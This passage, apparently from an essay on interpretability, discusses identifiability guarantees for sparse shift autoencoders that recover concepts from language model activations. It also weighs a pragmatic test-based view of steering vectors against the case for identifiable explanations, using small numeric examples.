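Some methods are mathematically guaranteed to recover the right variables if the data meet certain conditions. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) presents one that learns from pairs of texts whose activations differ because a few concepts have changed. Nobody has to label which concepts changed. According to Joshi and colleagues, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, if the pairs contain enough different combinations of changes.

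A weaker guarantee would be of little use for steering. Some methods recover the concepts only up to an unknown linear mixture *L*. Adding the learned vector for concept *k* then changes every concept *j* by an amount *L*ⱼₖ. Suppose the two concepts are how much the model likes a task and how harmful the task seems, and

*L* = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The vector that should raise liking by 1 also raises apparent harmfulness by 0.5. Recovery up to order and scale removes the two off-diagonal numbers, so each vector changes one concept.

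The theory's conditions on the data matter most. If liking falls whenever harmfulness rises in every pair, no method can separate the two using those pairs alone. Persona prompts supply the missing variation because they can reverse a preference without changing how harmful the task is. Researchers who fit ordinary probes can also apply the theory by checking their data for this variation.

Joshi and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only what the activations represent. A method can perfectly recover how much a model likes a task from activations that don't affect its choices. Showing that the model uses the variable still requires an intervention.

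### The pragmatic reply

Many people who use steering don't need to find the one true vector. If two vectors make a model equally cautious on every prompt that matters, either will do. Méloux and colleagues accept as reasonable the view that an explanation only has to predict behaviour or allow someone to change it. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks.

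Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real task. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when the question is rephrased, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that researchers who know which explanations the evidence hasn't ruled out will know what failures to expect. This is plausible, but they concede that extensive testing addresses part of the problem and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures. For a developer with a narrow product and a good test set, the pragmatic reply seems right.

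Two vectors that have the same effect on some prompts can have different effects on others. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) had identical effects on two prompts. On a third prompt with gradient (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) does nothing, while (0, 2, 2) changes the margin by 2. A developer who tested only the first two prompts would have no reason to prefer either vector.

The reply also fails when the goal is to read the model instead of steering it. For an activation of (3, 0, 0), the reading is 3 along (1, 0, 0) and zero along (0, 2, 2). An auditor who chose (0, 2, 2) because it steered well could therefore miss a strong preference.
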